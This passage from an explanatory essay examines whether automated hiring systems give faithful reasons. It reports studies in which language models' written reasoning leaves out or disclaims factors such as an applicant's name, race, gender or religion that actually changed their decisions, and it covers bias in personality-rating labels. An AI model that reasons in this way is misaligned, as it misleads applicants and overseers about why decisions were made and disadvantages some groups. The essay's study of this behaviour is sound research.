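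Differences between groups are harder to interpret. *Invisible Filters* (2025) compared anonymised interview transcripts from 99 people in India and 95 in the United Kingdom. GPT-4o's scores differed significantly on all four job-related measures, favouring Western-style answers. The researchers then gave each of 50 Indian transcripts eight different identities. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) reports that the gap between the countries remained after these swaps, and that *Invisible Filters* attributed it to features of the language. A reason such as "her answers were hard to follow" could therefore be faithful and still penalise a way of speaking that is common in one country. The scores alone do not show whether the answers also differed in quality.

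Written applications are an easier test because a researcher can decide in advance which candidate is better qualified. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), most models judged more than 95% of the clearest comparisons correctly, but many fell below 90% on the closest ones. Most errors came from models failing to choose when one candidate was better.

### What a genuine quotation proves

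Language models sometimes invent quotations, so it is sensible to check that the quoted words occur in the transcript, which a program can do by simple text matching. If the explanation of Amara's score quotes "I just write a list before bed", the check will pass, but it won't show whether the remark is good evidence of being organised or whether it raised her score. Testing whether it raised her score means removing the remark and scoring the transcript again, preferably several times because a language model's score may vary even when the transcript stays the same.

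Text matching filtered out little in Alsayed's study. In the final test, 608 of the 614 judgements that needed a quotation passed. Adding the check, along with rules about what the quotations had to establish, reduced firm recommendations from 200 to 195 and conflicts with the reference answers from nine to eight. In an earlier round, conflicts stayed at 26. The reference answers came mostly from a language model, so they can't show which recommendations were correct.

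The interview study has a similar lesson about predictions that come with quotations. GPT-5 was right 44.5% of the time when it quoted a follow-up answer, compared with 39.7% when it quoted only core answers. Predicting the most common answer, which uses no transcript, was also 7.3 points more accurate on the dilemmas where GPT-5 quoted follow-ups. Those dilemmas were easier, so GPT-5's higher accuracy on them isn't evidence that the follow-ups helped.

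The quoted material may still have affected the predictions. In the cases where GPT-5 quoted a follow-up, 32 predictions changed from wrong to right and 21 from right to wrong when it had the follow-ups. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, and others may be real effects that made the prediction worse. Because a quotation can change a prediction without improving it, accuracy can't show whether the quotation was a faithful reason.

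Su and colleagues also tested what happens when a second model explains a first model's result. Claude Opus 5.5 looked for relevant evidence in an informed audit, where it knew the person's answer and GPT-5's prediction, and in a blind audit, where it knew neither. The blind figures below follow from the accuracies they report.

| GPT-5's prediction | Informed audit found evidence | Blind audit found evidence |
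|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63% | 53% |
| Wrong | 15% | 51% |

A program confirmed that all the quotations in both audits were genuine, but whether the auditor found "evidence" depended heavily on what it knew about the outcome. The rules partly explain this, since they required the informed auditor to answer "no" for a wrong prediction if a passage supported GPT-5's choice as strongly as the person's. The informed auditor also checked only 60 of the correct predictions. Still, a recruiter who asks a second model to explain a score puts that model in the informed auditor's position, and an hour of transcript will usually contain some sentence that fits the score.

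When the blind auditor did find evidence in genuine quotations, the option it favoured matched the person's own choice in only 35% of cases. Choosing the most common answer without reading the transcript would have been right in 48% of the same cases.

### Reasoning that omits what changed the answer

Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, then looking at the cases where the answer changes. *Thought Branches* (2025), summarising earlier work that includes a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, reports that a hint can change a model's answers even if its reasoning never mentions the hint.

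Later studies applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint. For each question, all six point to the same wrong answer, so differences between hints cannot come from some wrong answers being more tempting. One hint attributes the answer to a Stanford professor, another claims that the model gave it in an earlier conversation, and a third hides it in what looks like the question's answer key. The paper notes that its explicit wording may make models follow the hints and mention them more often than in earlier work. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models do.

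In hiring, unlike in an exam question with a planted answer, nobody knows in advance what to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search in four steps.

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect decisions, such as gender or a formal tone.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of an application, one with more of the factor and one with less.
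3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The program looks at the pairs where the decision changed. If more than 30% of them cite the factor as a reason, it drops the factor. Otherwise it reports the factor, provided that the changes go mainly in one direction.

If *D*⁺ is the number of pairs in which only the first version succeeds, *D*⁻ the number in which only the second does, and *n* the total, the size of the effect is

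$$\Delta = \frac{D^{+} - D^{-}}{n}$$

Subtracting *D*⁻ matters because a model may change its mind at random, which should produce about as many changes in each direction.

In 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In the published example, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as acceptable in the other.

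Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring decisions using 1,336 résumés. Five models favoured women, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people; no gender or race effects ran the other way. Most effects were between 3 and 5 points. One model also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points for a job that did not require Spanish. The researchers point out that a factor the model doesn't mention isn't necessarily improper, and that the edited résumés may sometimes differ in more than the intended way.

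Models differ widely in how often their reasoning mentions such factors. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. But reasoning can mention a factor without admitting that it influenced the decision. On loan applications, Grok's reasoning described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant". The program counts this as a mention, although it would be false if the details had affected the decision.

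### One résumé under two names

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 4 Sonnet read the same résumé twice, with only the name and pronouns changed. The résumé was for an information technology job at Meta with over 200 applicants and 20 interviews, and the instructions told the model not to discriminate.

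| | Tamika Williams (she/her) | Todd Baker (he/him) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Interview | Reject |
| Experience | About 20 years, a strength | Over 20 years, a strength |
| Military and government background | "Core IT skills are transferable" | May not put him in the top tier |
| Format of the résumé | Could be more polished, but not decisive | Could be more polished, then "outdated" |
| Technology | May not match Meta's needs | No mention of modern or cloud technology |
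| Race or gender | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Each assessment is convincing on its own, but comparing them shows that the stated concerns cannot explain the different decisions, because both résumés have the same layout and describe the same military background. The concerns may still have counted against Todd. He might have got the interview with a more polished résumé, so "rejected partly for the format" could be true.

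This pair doesn't prove that the name made the difference, since the model might also have changed its answer on a second reading of Todd's résumé. The evidence comes from the whole set, where the model's interview rate in this setting was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and for female candidates. The decision changed on 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of them. Some of those changes may have been random, with no influence to acknowledge, but chance does not produce a consistent gap of that size.

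Karvonen and Marks also edited the internal numbers of four other models. They found patterns in these numbers that differ between Black and White names or between male and female names, and set them to a neutral midpoint. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points. This links the decisions to the models' internal representation of race and gender much more directly than reading their written reasoning could.

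Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models with 24,024 pairs of applications each and report that the direction of bias reversed between model generations. Only one of the models favoured names associated with White people. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) concludes that recent models show less bias by gender and race but still favour certain educational backgrounds. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of under 2 points in a simple test and up to 11 after adding details about the employer, so the amount of context may explain part of the difference between their results and these.

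### When the written reasoning does the work

A good counterargument is that some tasks are too hard for a model to solve without writing out the steps. If it has to compare six long answers with a twelve-point marking scheme, its notes may be the only place where the intermediate results exist. Arcuschin and colleagues cite recent work that makes this argument and distinguishes reasoning that carries out a computation from reasoning that rationalises its result. Karvonen and Marks similarly suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on demanding tasks, while screening résumés is easy enough for a model to decide first and then produce a plausible explanation.

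Their own results show that the writing can matter even there. With details about Meta in the prompt, three leading models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gap disappeared when they had to write one or two sentences before answering. So asking for reasoning changed the decisions, although this doesn't show that the content of the sentences was responsible. The gap came back when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates.

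*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test itself on the grounds that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model told that a professor favours an answer might look for arguments for that answer, then choose it because of those arguments. A model can also mention the hint in a final check even though the hint had no influence. The paper examines three small and medium-sized models on multi-step questions, so its findings may not carry over to the largest models.

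In Todd's case, his name may have led the model to write harsher remarks about his résumé, and those remarks may then have led to his rejection. The explanation would be faithful about the last step but omit the influence of his name. *Thought Branches* proposes looking for this by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning and comparing the distributions of answers. If rejections become common only after the sentence about the "outdated" format, that sentence probably matters. If they are already common after the first line, the rest contributes little.

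More reasoning does not seem to stop models from leaving out factors that influenced their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with a related model that lacked the same reasoning training. On loan decisions, both models' reasoning left out the same number of influential factors. Even when a task requires written steps, those steps may not include everything that influenced the answer.

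An employer can at least make the last step of the decision explicit. In Alsayed's system, the language model judges whether an answer gives positive, negative or insufficient evidence on each of three criteria, and a fixed rule turns those judgements into a decision. One verified negative means "do not advance", three verified positives mean "advance", and in all other cases the system defers the decision. The three judgements act as a concept bottleneck expressed in words. If the rule turns an applicant down, "because of the negative judgement on criterion two" is a faithful reason for that step. The language model still makes the judgement on criterion two, and the employer can test it by giving the model the same answer under another name.

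## Accurate reasons that should not count, and what applicants are owed

An employer that has tested its system in these ways may know what its decisions depend on, but it still has to ask whether those are good reasons for rejecting someone. A French company dismissed an engineer, Asma Bougnaoui, because a customer had objected to her headscarf, and told her so. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that a customer's wish not to deal with a woman in a headscarf cannot count as a genuine requirement of the job.

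A trait reason can have the same fault. "Rejected because he seemed unimaginative" may correctly describe how a model reached its score and still pass on a prejudice of the people whose ratings trained the model.

### Group differences in the labels

Escalante and colleagues looked for such prejudices in the First Impressions data. They labelled the speakers' sex and apparent ethnicity by hand, then compared how often each group's invitation labels were above the average. The table covers the 8,000 clips in the training and validation sets and uses the organisers' names for the groups.

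| Group | Share with an above-average invitation label |
|---|---|
| Men | 49.5% |
| Women | 56.0% |
| Asian | 56.2% |
| Caucasian | 53.9% |
| Afro-American | 44.4% |

US regulators generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence that a procedure disadvantages the lower group. For Afro-American speakers the ratio is 0.444/0.562, or 0.79, so an employer that invited everyone above the average would fall just below that threshold. Compared with Caucasian speakers, rather than the group with the highest rate, the ratio is 0.82, which would pass.

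Escalante and colleagues also report an average score for each group, but these averages can't all be right. Men average 0.539 and women 0.589, so the average for everyone must lie between those figures, but none of the three ethnic groups averages more than 0.515. The shares in the table do not have this problem.

The traits differ between groups too. The next table shows correlations between belonging to a group and each label.

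| Label | Woman | Caucasian | Afro-American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.169 | 0.083 | −0.100 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.081 | 0.056 | −0.074 |
| Extraversion | 0.207 | 0.039 | −0.068 |
| Agreeableness | −0.023 | 0.061 | −0.068 |
| Neuroticism, reversed | 0.054 | 0.047 | −0.053 |
| Invitation | 0.069 | 0.052 | −0.068 |

Most of these correlations are small, but they can still matter, because a correlation with group membership depends on the size of the group as well as the gap between groups. The invitation correlations for women and for Afro-American speakers are almost equal in size, although the gap is 6.5 percentage points between men and women and 9.5 between Caucasian and Afro-American speakers. This is probably because few of the speakers were labelled Afro-American, which makes the correlation smaller for the same gap.

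Escalante and colleagues stress that the correlations are statistically very strong. They somewhat overstate this, because the 10,000 clips come from only about 3,000 videos, and several clips of one woman are not independent evidence about women. But even with one clip per video, a correlation of 0.069 would be nearly four times its standard error, so the difference between the sexes is unlikely to be due to chance.

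It is harder to say how much of the difference is prejudice. Women and men on YouTube may have made different kinds of videos, and some groups may have had better cameras or lighting. The labels alone cannot separate the observers' reaction to a speaker's sex from their reaction to what she was doing. Jacques Junior and colleagues' analysis of the original votes, mentioned at the beginning, suggests that at least part of the difference is bias.

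*First Impressions* reproduces average faces that illustrate the link between trait ratings and sex. For each trait, researchers made one average face from the 100 people with the highest ratings and another from the 100 with the lowest. The average face for high openness looks female and the one for low openness looks male. The same is true of extraversion.

### Age

Escalante and colleagues also sorted the speakers into eight age groups, leaving out 13 who were under 14. Speakers under 19 or over 60 were less likely than not to get an above-average label. Between those ages, women's chances were highest at 19 to 24 and then declined, while men's rose steadily. Escalante and colleagues suggest that likability may have counted for women, and perceived experience and authority for men, but this is a guess because nobody asked the workers.

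The correlation between age group and invitation score, offered as confirmation, is 0.126 for men and 0.074 for women. The women's correlation has the wrong sign, because it would be negative if their scores simply fell with age. Low scores for teenage girls could explain why it is positive, in which case a single correlation is a poor summary of the pattern.

The winning BU-NKU system reproduced much of this. Its predictions for men over 25 were very similar to the labels. Its predictions for women rose and fell much as the labels did, but peaked at 25 to 32. The system did not receive the speakers' ages, but age is visible in a face.

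If this system rejected a 50-year-old woman, she would read that she seemed low in agreeableness or extraversion. Her age would not appear in the explanation, because the template covers only the five traits.

### How "low apparent openness" can restate a group difference

Of all the traits, openness has the strongest correlation with being labelled Afro-American and the second strongest with sex, so a reason that cites low openness applies to some groups more often than to others. If half the speakers are women and the openness labels follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.169 with sex means that about 57% of men and 43% of women are below average on openness. A system could give this reason to many more men than women without mentioning sex.

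An example with invented numbers shows the effect on one person. Suppose observers rate Black speakers 0.06 lower on openness than white speakers who say and do the same things. A sequential system, which decides whom to invite from trait scores alone, is trained on these ratings. It gives openness a weight of 0.4 and invites everyone who scores above 0.50, which is also the average for every trait.

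Joel, who is Black, gets an openness score of 0.46. His other traits add 0.01 to his invitation score:

$$0.50 + 0.01 + 0.4 \times (0.46 - 0.50) = 0.494$$

The system rejects him "due to low apparent openness". This reason passes the intervention test from the section on testing, because with average openness he would score 0.51 and get an interview. But if the observers had rated him as they rate white speakers, his openness score would have been 0.52 and his invitation score 0.518. His entire disadvantage on openness comes from the observers' reaction to his ethnicity.

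The explanation is accurate. The score was low, it decided the outcome, and observers would find Joel less imaginative. The leakage measures discussed earlier would not detect a problem either, because they use the observers' labels as the ground truth.

The phrase "low apparent openness" makes the prejudice harder to notice. Any recruiter would have noticed it if the system had written "rejected because observers rate Black speakers lower". The actual wording sounds like a finding about Joel, so he might try to seem more imaginative next time.

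Escalante and colleagues suggest that explanations could include information about bias in the data. Joel could also be told that observers gave Black speakers in the system's training data lower openness scores, and that he would have been invited without that difference. This would be much more useful to him. But to calculate the effect of the bias, the employer would need to record or guess applicants' ethnicity, and would need better evidence than a raw group difference to know how much of the gap to remove.

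### Explaining the interviewer instead of screening the applicant

The organisers of the contest did not want anyone to use such models to reject people. According to Escalante and colleagues, the aim should be a system that looks at a person's face and explains why a biased human assessor disliked it and denied them an interview, rather than a system that might itself "dislike a person's face" and deny the interview. The 2018 preprint and the journal version both contain this warning.

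Escalante and colleagues took a firmer position in the journal version than in the preprint. In the review of earlier work on interviews, they added the objection to hiring by apparent personality mentioned at the beginning, and the conclusion that automated tools are "not for pre-screening the candidates".

Both versions also contain passages that a company could quote to support the use that the new sentence rules out. A little earlier, they say that recruitment could benefit from automated screening in some initial stages if other information, such as a paper résumé, accompanies the video. They also call the contest a realistic scenario in which a recruiter needs an explanation for a machine's recommendation.

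HireVue, which sells video interview assessments, wrote in *The Impact of First Impressions on Hiring* that it was excited by the potential of the First Impressions data. A later version of the post, *How to make a great first impression at a job interview* (Zuloaga, 2025), says that HireVue removes "first impression" bias from hiring. A model can't do this if its training labels are first impressions, because training makes it better at reproducing them. It would need other labels, such as how people later performed at work.

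The organisers' preferred use is more defensible, but it requires different evidence. Suppose Karin interviews applicants for a bank, and a model trained on her past decisions predicts that she will reject those in dim rooms. A faithful explanation of the model's prediction would cite the dim room. But Karin may not care about the room and may be rejecting people who look tired, which is more common in bad light. To explain Karin's decisions, the bank would have to show her matched videos that differ only in brightness, or only in how tired the applicant looks, and see which difference changes her decisions.

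The contest's models are even further from explaining a particular interviewer, because they learned from the merged votes of about 2,500 online workers. Such a model may reveal a prejudice that many people share, which would be useful in training interviewers, but Karin could reasonably reply that her own judgments may differ from those of the workers.

### The case for automated assessment

Personnel psychologists have a serious argument for assessing personality automatically. Applicants can answer the usual questionnaires with what they think the employer wants to hear. Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* therefore presents automated video interviews as a possible alternative. Louis Hickman and colleagues tested the idea on four samples of mock video interviews, for which they also collected self-ratings and interviewers' ratings of the Big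 Five personality traits.

SIOP, the society of industrial and organizational psychologists, explains that the method is based on the assumption that traits show in what people say, how they say it and how they act. In its brief on the study, SIOP advises organisations to be cautious because some findings were mixed. It is also unclear how well the method resists faking, because the participants in the mock interviews had less reason to fake than someone who needs the job.

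Psychologists measure the value of a selection method by its validity, usually the correlation between people's scores on it and their later job performance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) combined many earlier studies. The last column below converts some of its estimates into the chance that someone who scores in the upper half on a method is also in the upper half on performance, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

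| Method | Validity | Chance of upper-half performance |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and marking for everyone) | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of mental ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.19 | 56% |

These figures give some support to automation, because an informal chat with a recruiter does little better than a coin toss and a machine doesn't have to be very good to match it. A customer of Retorio, a Munich company that scores personality from video, makes this point in an article on downes.ca. He thinks the bigger question is whether "we" judge character better or worse than the software does.

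They also show how little a trait reason could justify on its own. Suppose a system's conscientiousness score has a correlation of 0.37 with a questionnaire, the average that Dai and colleagues found across traits in written interviews. If the score predicts performance only through what the questionnaire measures, its validity is

$$0.37 \times 0.19 \approx 0.07$$

An applicant in the upper half on such a score has about a 52% chance of being in the upper half on performance. The real validity could be higher, because a score may also pick up useful things that the questionnaire misses. The chatbot interviews in the previous section did add something to self-ratings. An employer would need to measure the validity for its own system and jobs.

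Retorio argues that peer ratings predict performance better than self-ratings, and says its model combines peer ratings with the Big Five. Such findings don't show that strangers who watch a short video would predict performance as well as peers do. *First Impressions* cites work by Olivola and Todorov in which people who judged strangers' characteristics from their appearance were generally less accurate than if they had ignored appearance.

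Measured validity can be misleading. *First Impressions* also describes an experiment in which quick judgments of competence from candidates' faces predicted the outcome of 72.4% of US Senate elections. The most natural explanation is that voters also respond to faces, not that faces show who will be a good senator. Managers may also respond to faces when they rate employees, so a system that favours people who look competent could predict managers' ratings without predicting how well anyone works.

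Averaging hundreds of people's judgments reduces the effect of individual prejudices, such as one recruiter's dislike of beards or another's dislike of accents, which is another argument for automation. But averaging doesn't cancel a prejudice that most of the observers share, and the group differences in the ChaLearn labels remained after the organisers combined more than 300,000 votes. An automated system is easier to test, though, because an employer can run the same test on it a thousand times, which would be impractical with a recruiter.

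Even a valid measure of personality would cover only part of what a job requires. The preprint by Escalante and colleagues lists seven things that employers assess: mental ability, personality, physical characteristics, interests and values, knowledge, work skills and social skills. Of these, the contest covered only apparent personality, and it did not distinguish between jobs, to keep its results general. A reason given without considering the job can hardly justify a decision about who should do it. For example, seeming reserved might matter a little for a tour guide and not at all for a bookkeeper.

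### Outside tests of commercial systems

Journalists at the Bavarian broadcaster BR tested Retorio's software in 2021. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, they changed one thing at a time and compared the trait scores.

| Change | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| A white actress wears glasses | Less conscientious |
| The same actress wears a headscarf | Much less neurotic |
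| A Black woman's video is darker | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| An Asian applicant has art or a bookshelf behind him | Much more conscientious, significantly less neurotic |
| The sound is different | Little effect |

Retorio replied that such factors also affect the assessment in a normal job interview. That may well be true, but Retorio in effect admits that "conscientious" in its system's reports can partly mean "sat in front of books". The reply is also a weak defence of a product that companies buy because they want something fairer than a normal interview. Retorio's *AI video interview* advertises personality profiles "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity".

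The test is limited because it involved only a few performers and measured trait scores, not anyone's chance of getting a job. The darkened video shows that brightness affects the scores, which could disadvantage people with darker skin or poor lighting. It doesn't prove racial bias, as Inverse hints it might, because both versions show the same woman. The headscarf improved the actress's score, so the clearest finding is that the scores are sensitive to things unrelated to personality, not that they reflect hostility to any group.

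Since changing the sound has little effect on the scores, an explanation from such a system that credits an applicant's warm voice needs strong evidence.

In 2022 Alene Rhea and colleagues audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two systems that predict personality from written material. The scores often changed when something irrelevant to the job changed. Crystal, for example, frequently gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither system could be considered a valid testing instrument.

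A basic rule of measurement is that a test with inconsistent scores can't predict much. If two versions of a test correlate at *r*, the test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of *r*, apart from chance. A reason that cites a trait score from Humantic AI or Crystal could state the score correctly without telling the applicant that another file format would have given her a different one.

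Researchers have since made such tests easier to repeat. The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine* lets people see how their Big Five scores change when they alter the lighting, put on glasses or apply a filter. *Behind the Screens* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2025) looks for bias in video interview assessments using counterfactual versions of an applicant that differ in a characteristic such as gender or ethnicity. These counterfactuals come closer to answering the question that the darkened video left unanswered.

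Public criticism did not end the use of personality scores for screening. On an undated page, Retorio lists training and the pre-screening of video applications among the uses of its product. In a description of its AI lab's work, BR (2023) still counted the investigation among its research on AI systems that can harm society.

A New York City law requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, mainly by comparing results between sexes and ethnic groups. Such an audit could detect a ratio like the 0.79 in the ChaLearn labels, but it would miss a score's dependence on file format if this affects every group equally. In comments on the city's rules, Stoyanovich (2023) drew attention to the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, which she had worked on, and recommended that job seekers help design and test the labels that inform them about hiring tools.

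### What European law asks of a reason

European law treats the quality of a reason separately from its truth. Discrimination law deals with quality, and it covers rules that look neutral but put people of one sex, ethnicity or age at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. "We only invite people with high apparent openness" is such a rule if it excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. With a validity close to zero, it would be very hard to defend as necessary. The law firm blog Kliemt.blog (2025) warns employers in Germany that they could be liable if their AI systems discriminate against applicants.

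Data protection law can require an explanation to be accurate. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract for about ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment found her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that someone in her position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

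The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that objects because of trade secrets must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

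This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect someone. An employer can't necessarily avoid it by having a recruiter click "confirm". In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives applicants a further right when a person makes the final decision with help from a high-risk system, a category that includes most recruitment tools. If the decision significantly and adversely affects them, they can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

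In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that amendments to the Act had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to recruitment. It is less clear whether applicants must also wait until then to use Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties.

The BU-NKU system shows how both rules might apply to a trait reason produced by a surrogate model. No court has ruled on it, so this only applies the rules' wording. Suppose an employer uses the system's score to reject Lena automatically and sends her the sentence "due to low apparent agreeableness". A random forest produced the score, and a separate decision tree produced the sentence. The tree was not part of the procedure actually applied to her, so the sentence should fail the Court's test even if the tree and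 the forest agree. Sending her the whole forest would also fail, because she could not understand it.

The employer could do better by changing Lena's trait estimates, running the forest again and reporting how her score changed. Even then, a court might object that the personal data the system started from was her face and voice, not an agreeableness score. Lena might fairly ask what in her video made her agreeableness score low.

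Under Article 86, the answer depends on what the recruiter did. If he looked only at the score, the sentence about agreeableness was not a main element of the decision, and giving it to Lena as the reason would mislead her. But he may have read the sentence, agreed that a disagreeable person would be bad for the team, and rejected her for that. The tree's sentence would then give the recruiter's actual reason, even though it was wrong about how the forest produced the score. Explaining the decision honestly would require telling Lena that the software wrote the sentence and that it did not describe how her score was produced, but that the recruiter relied on it.
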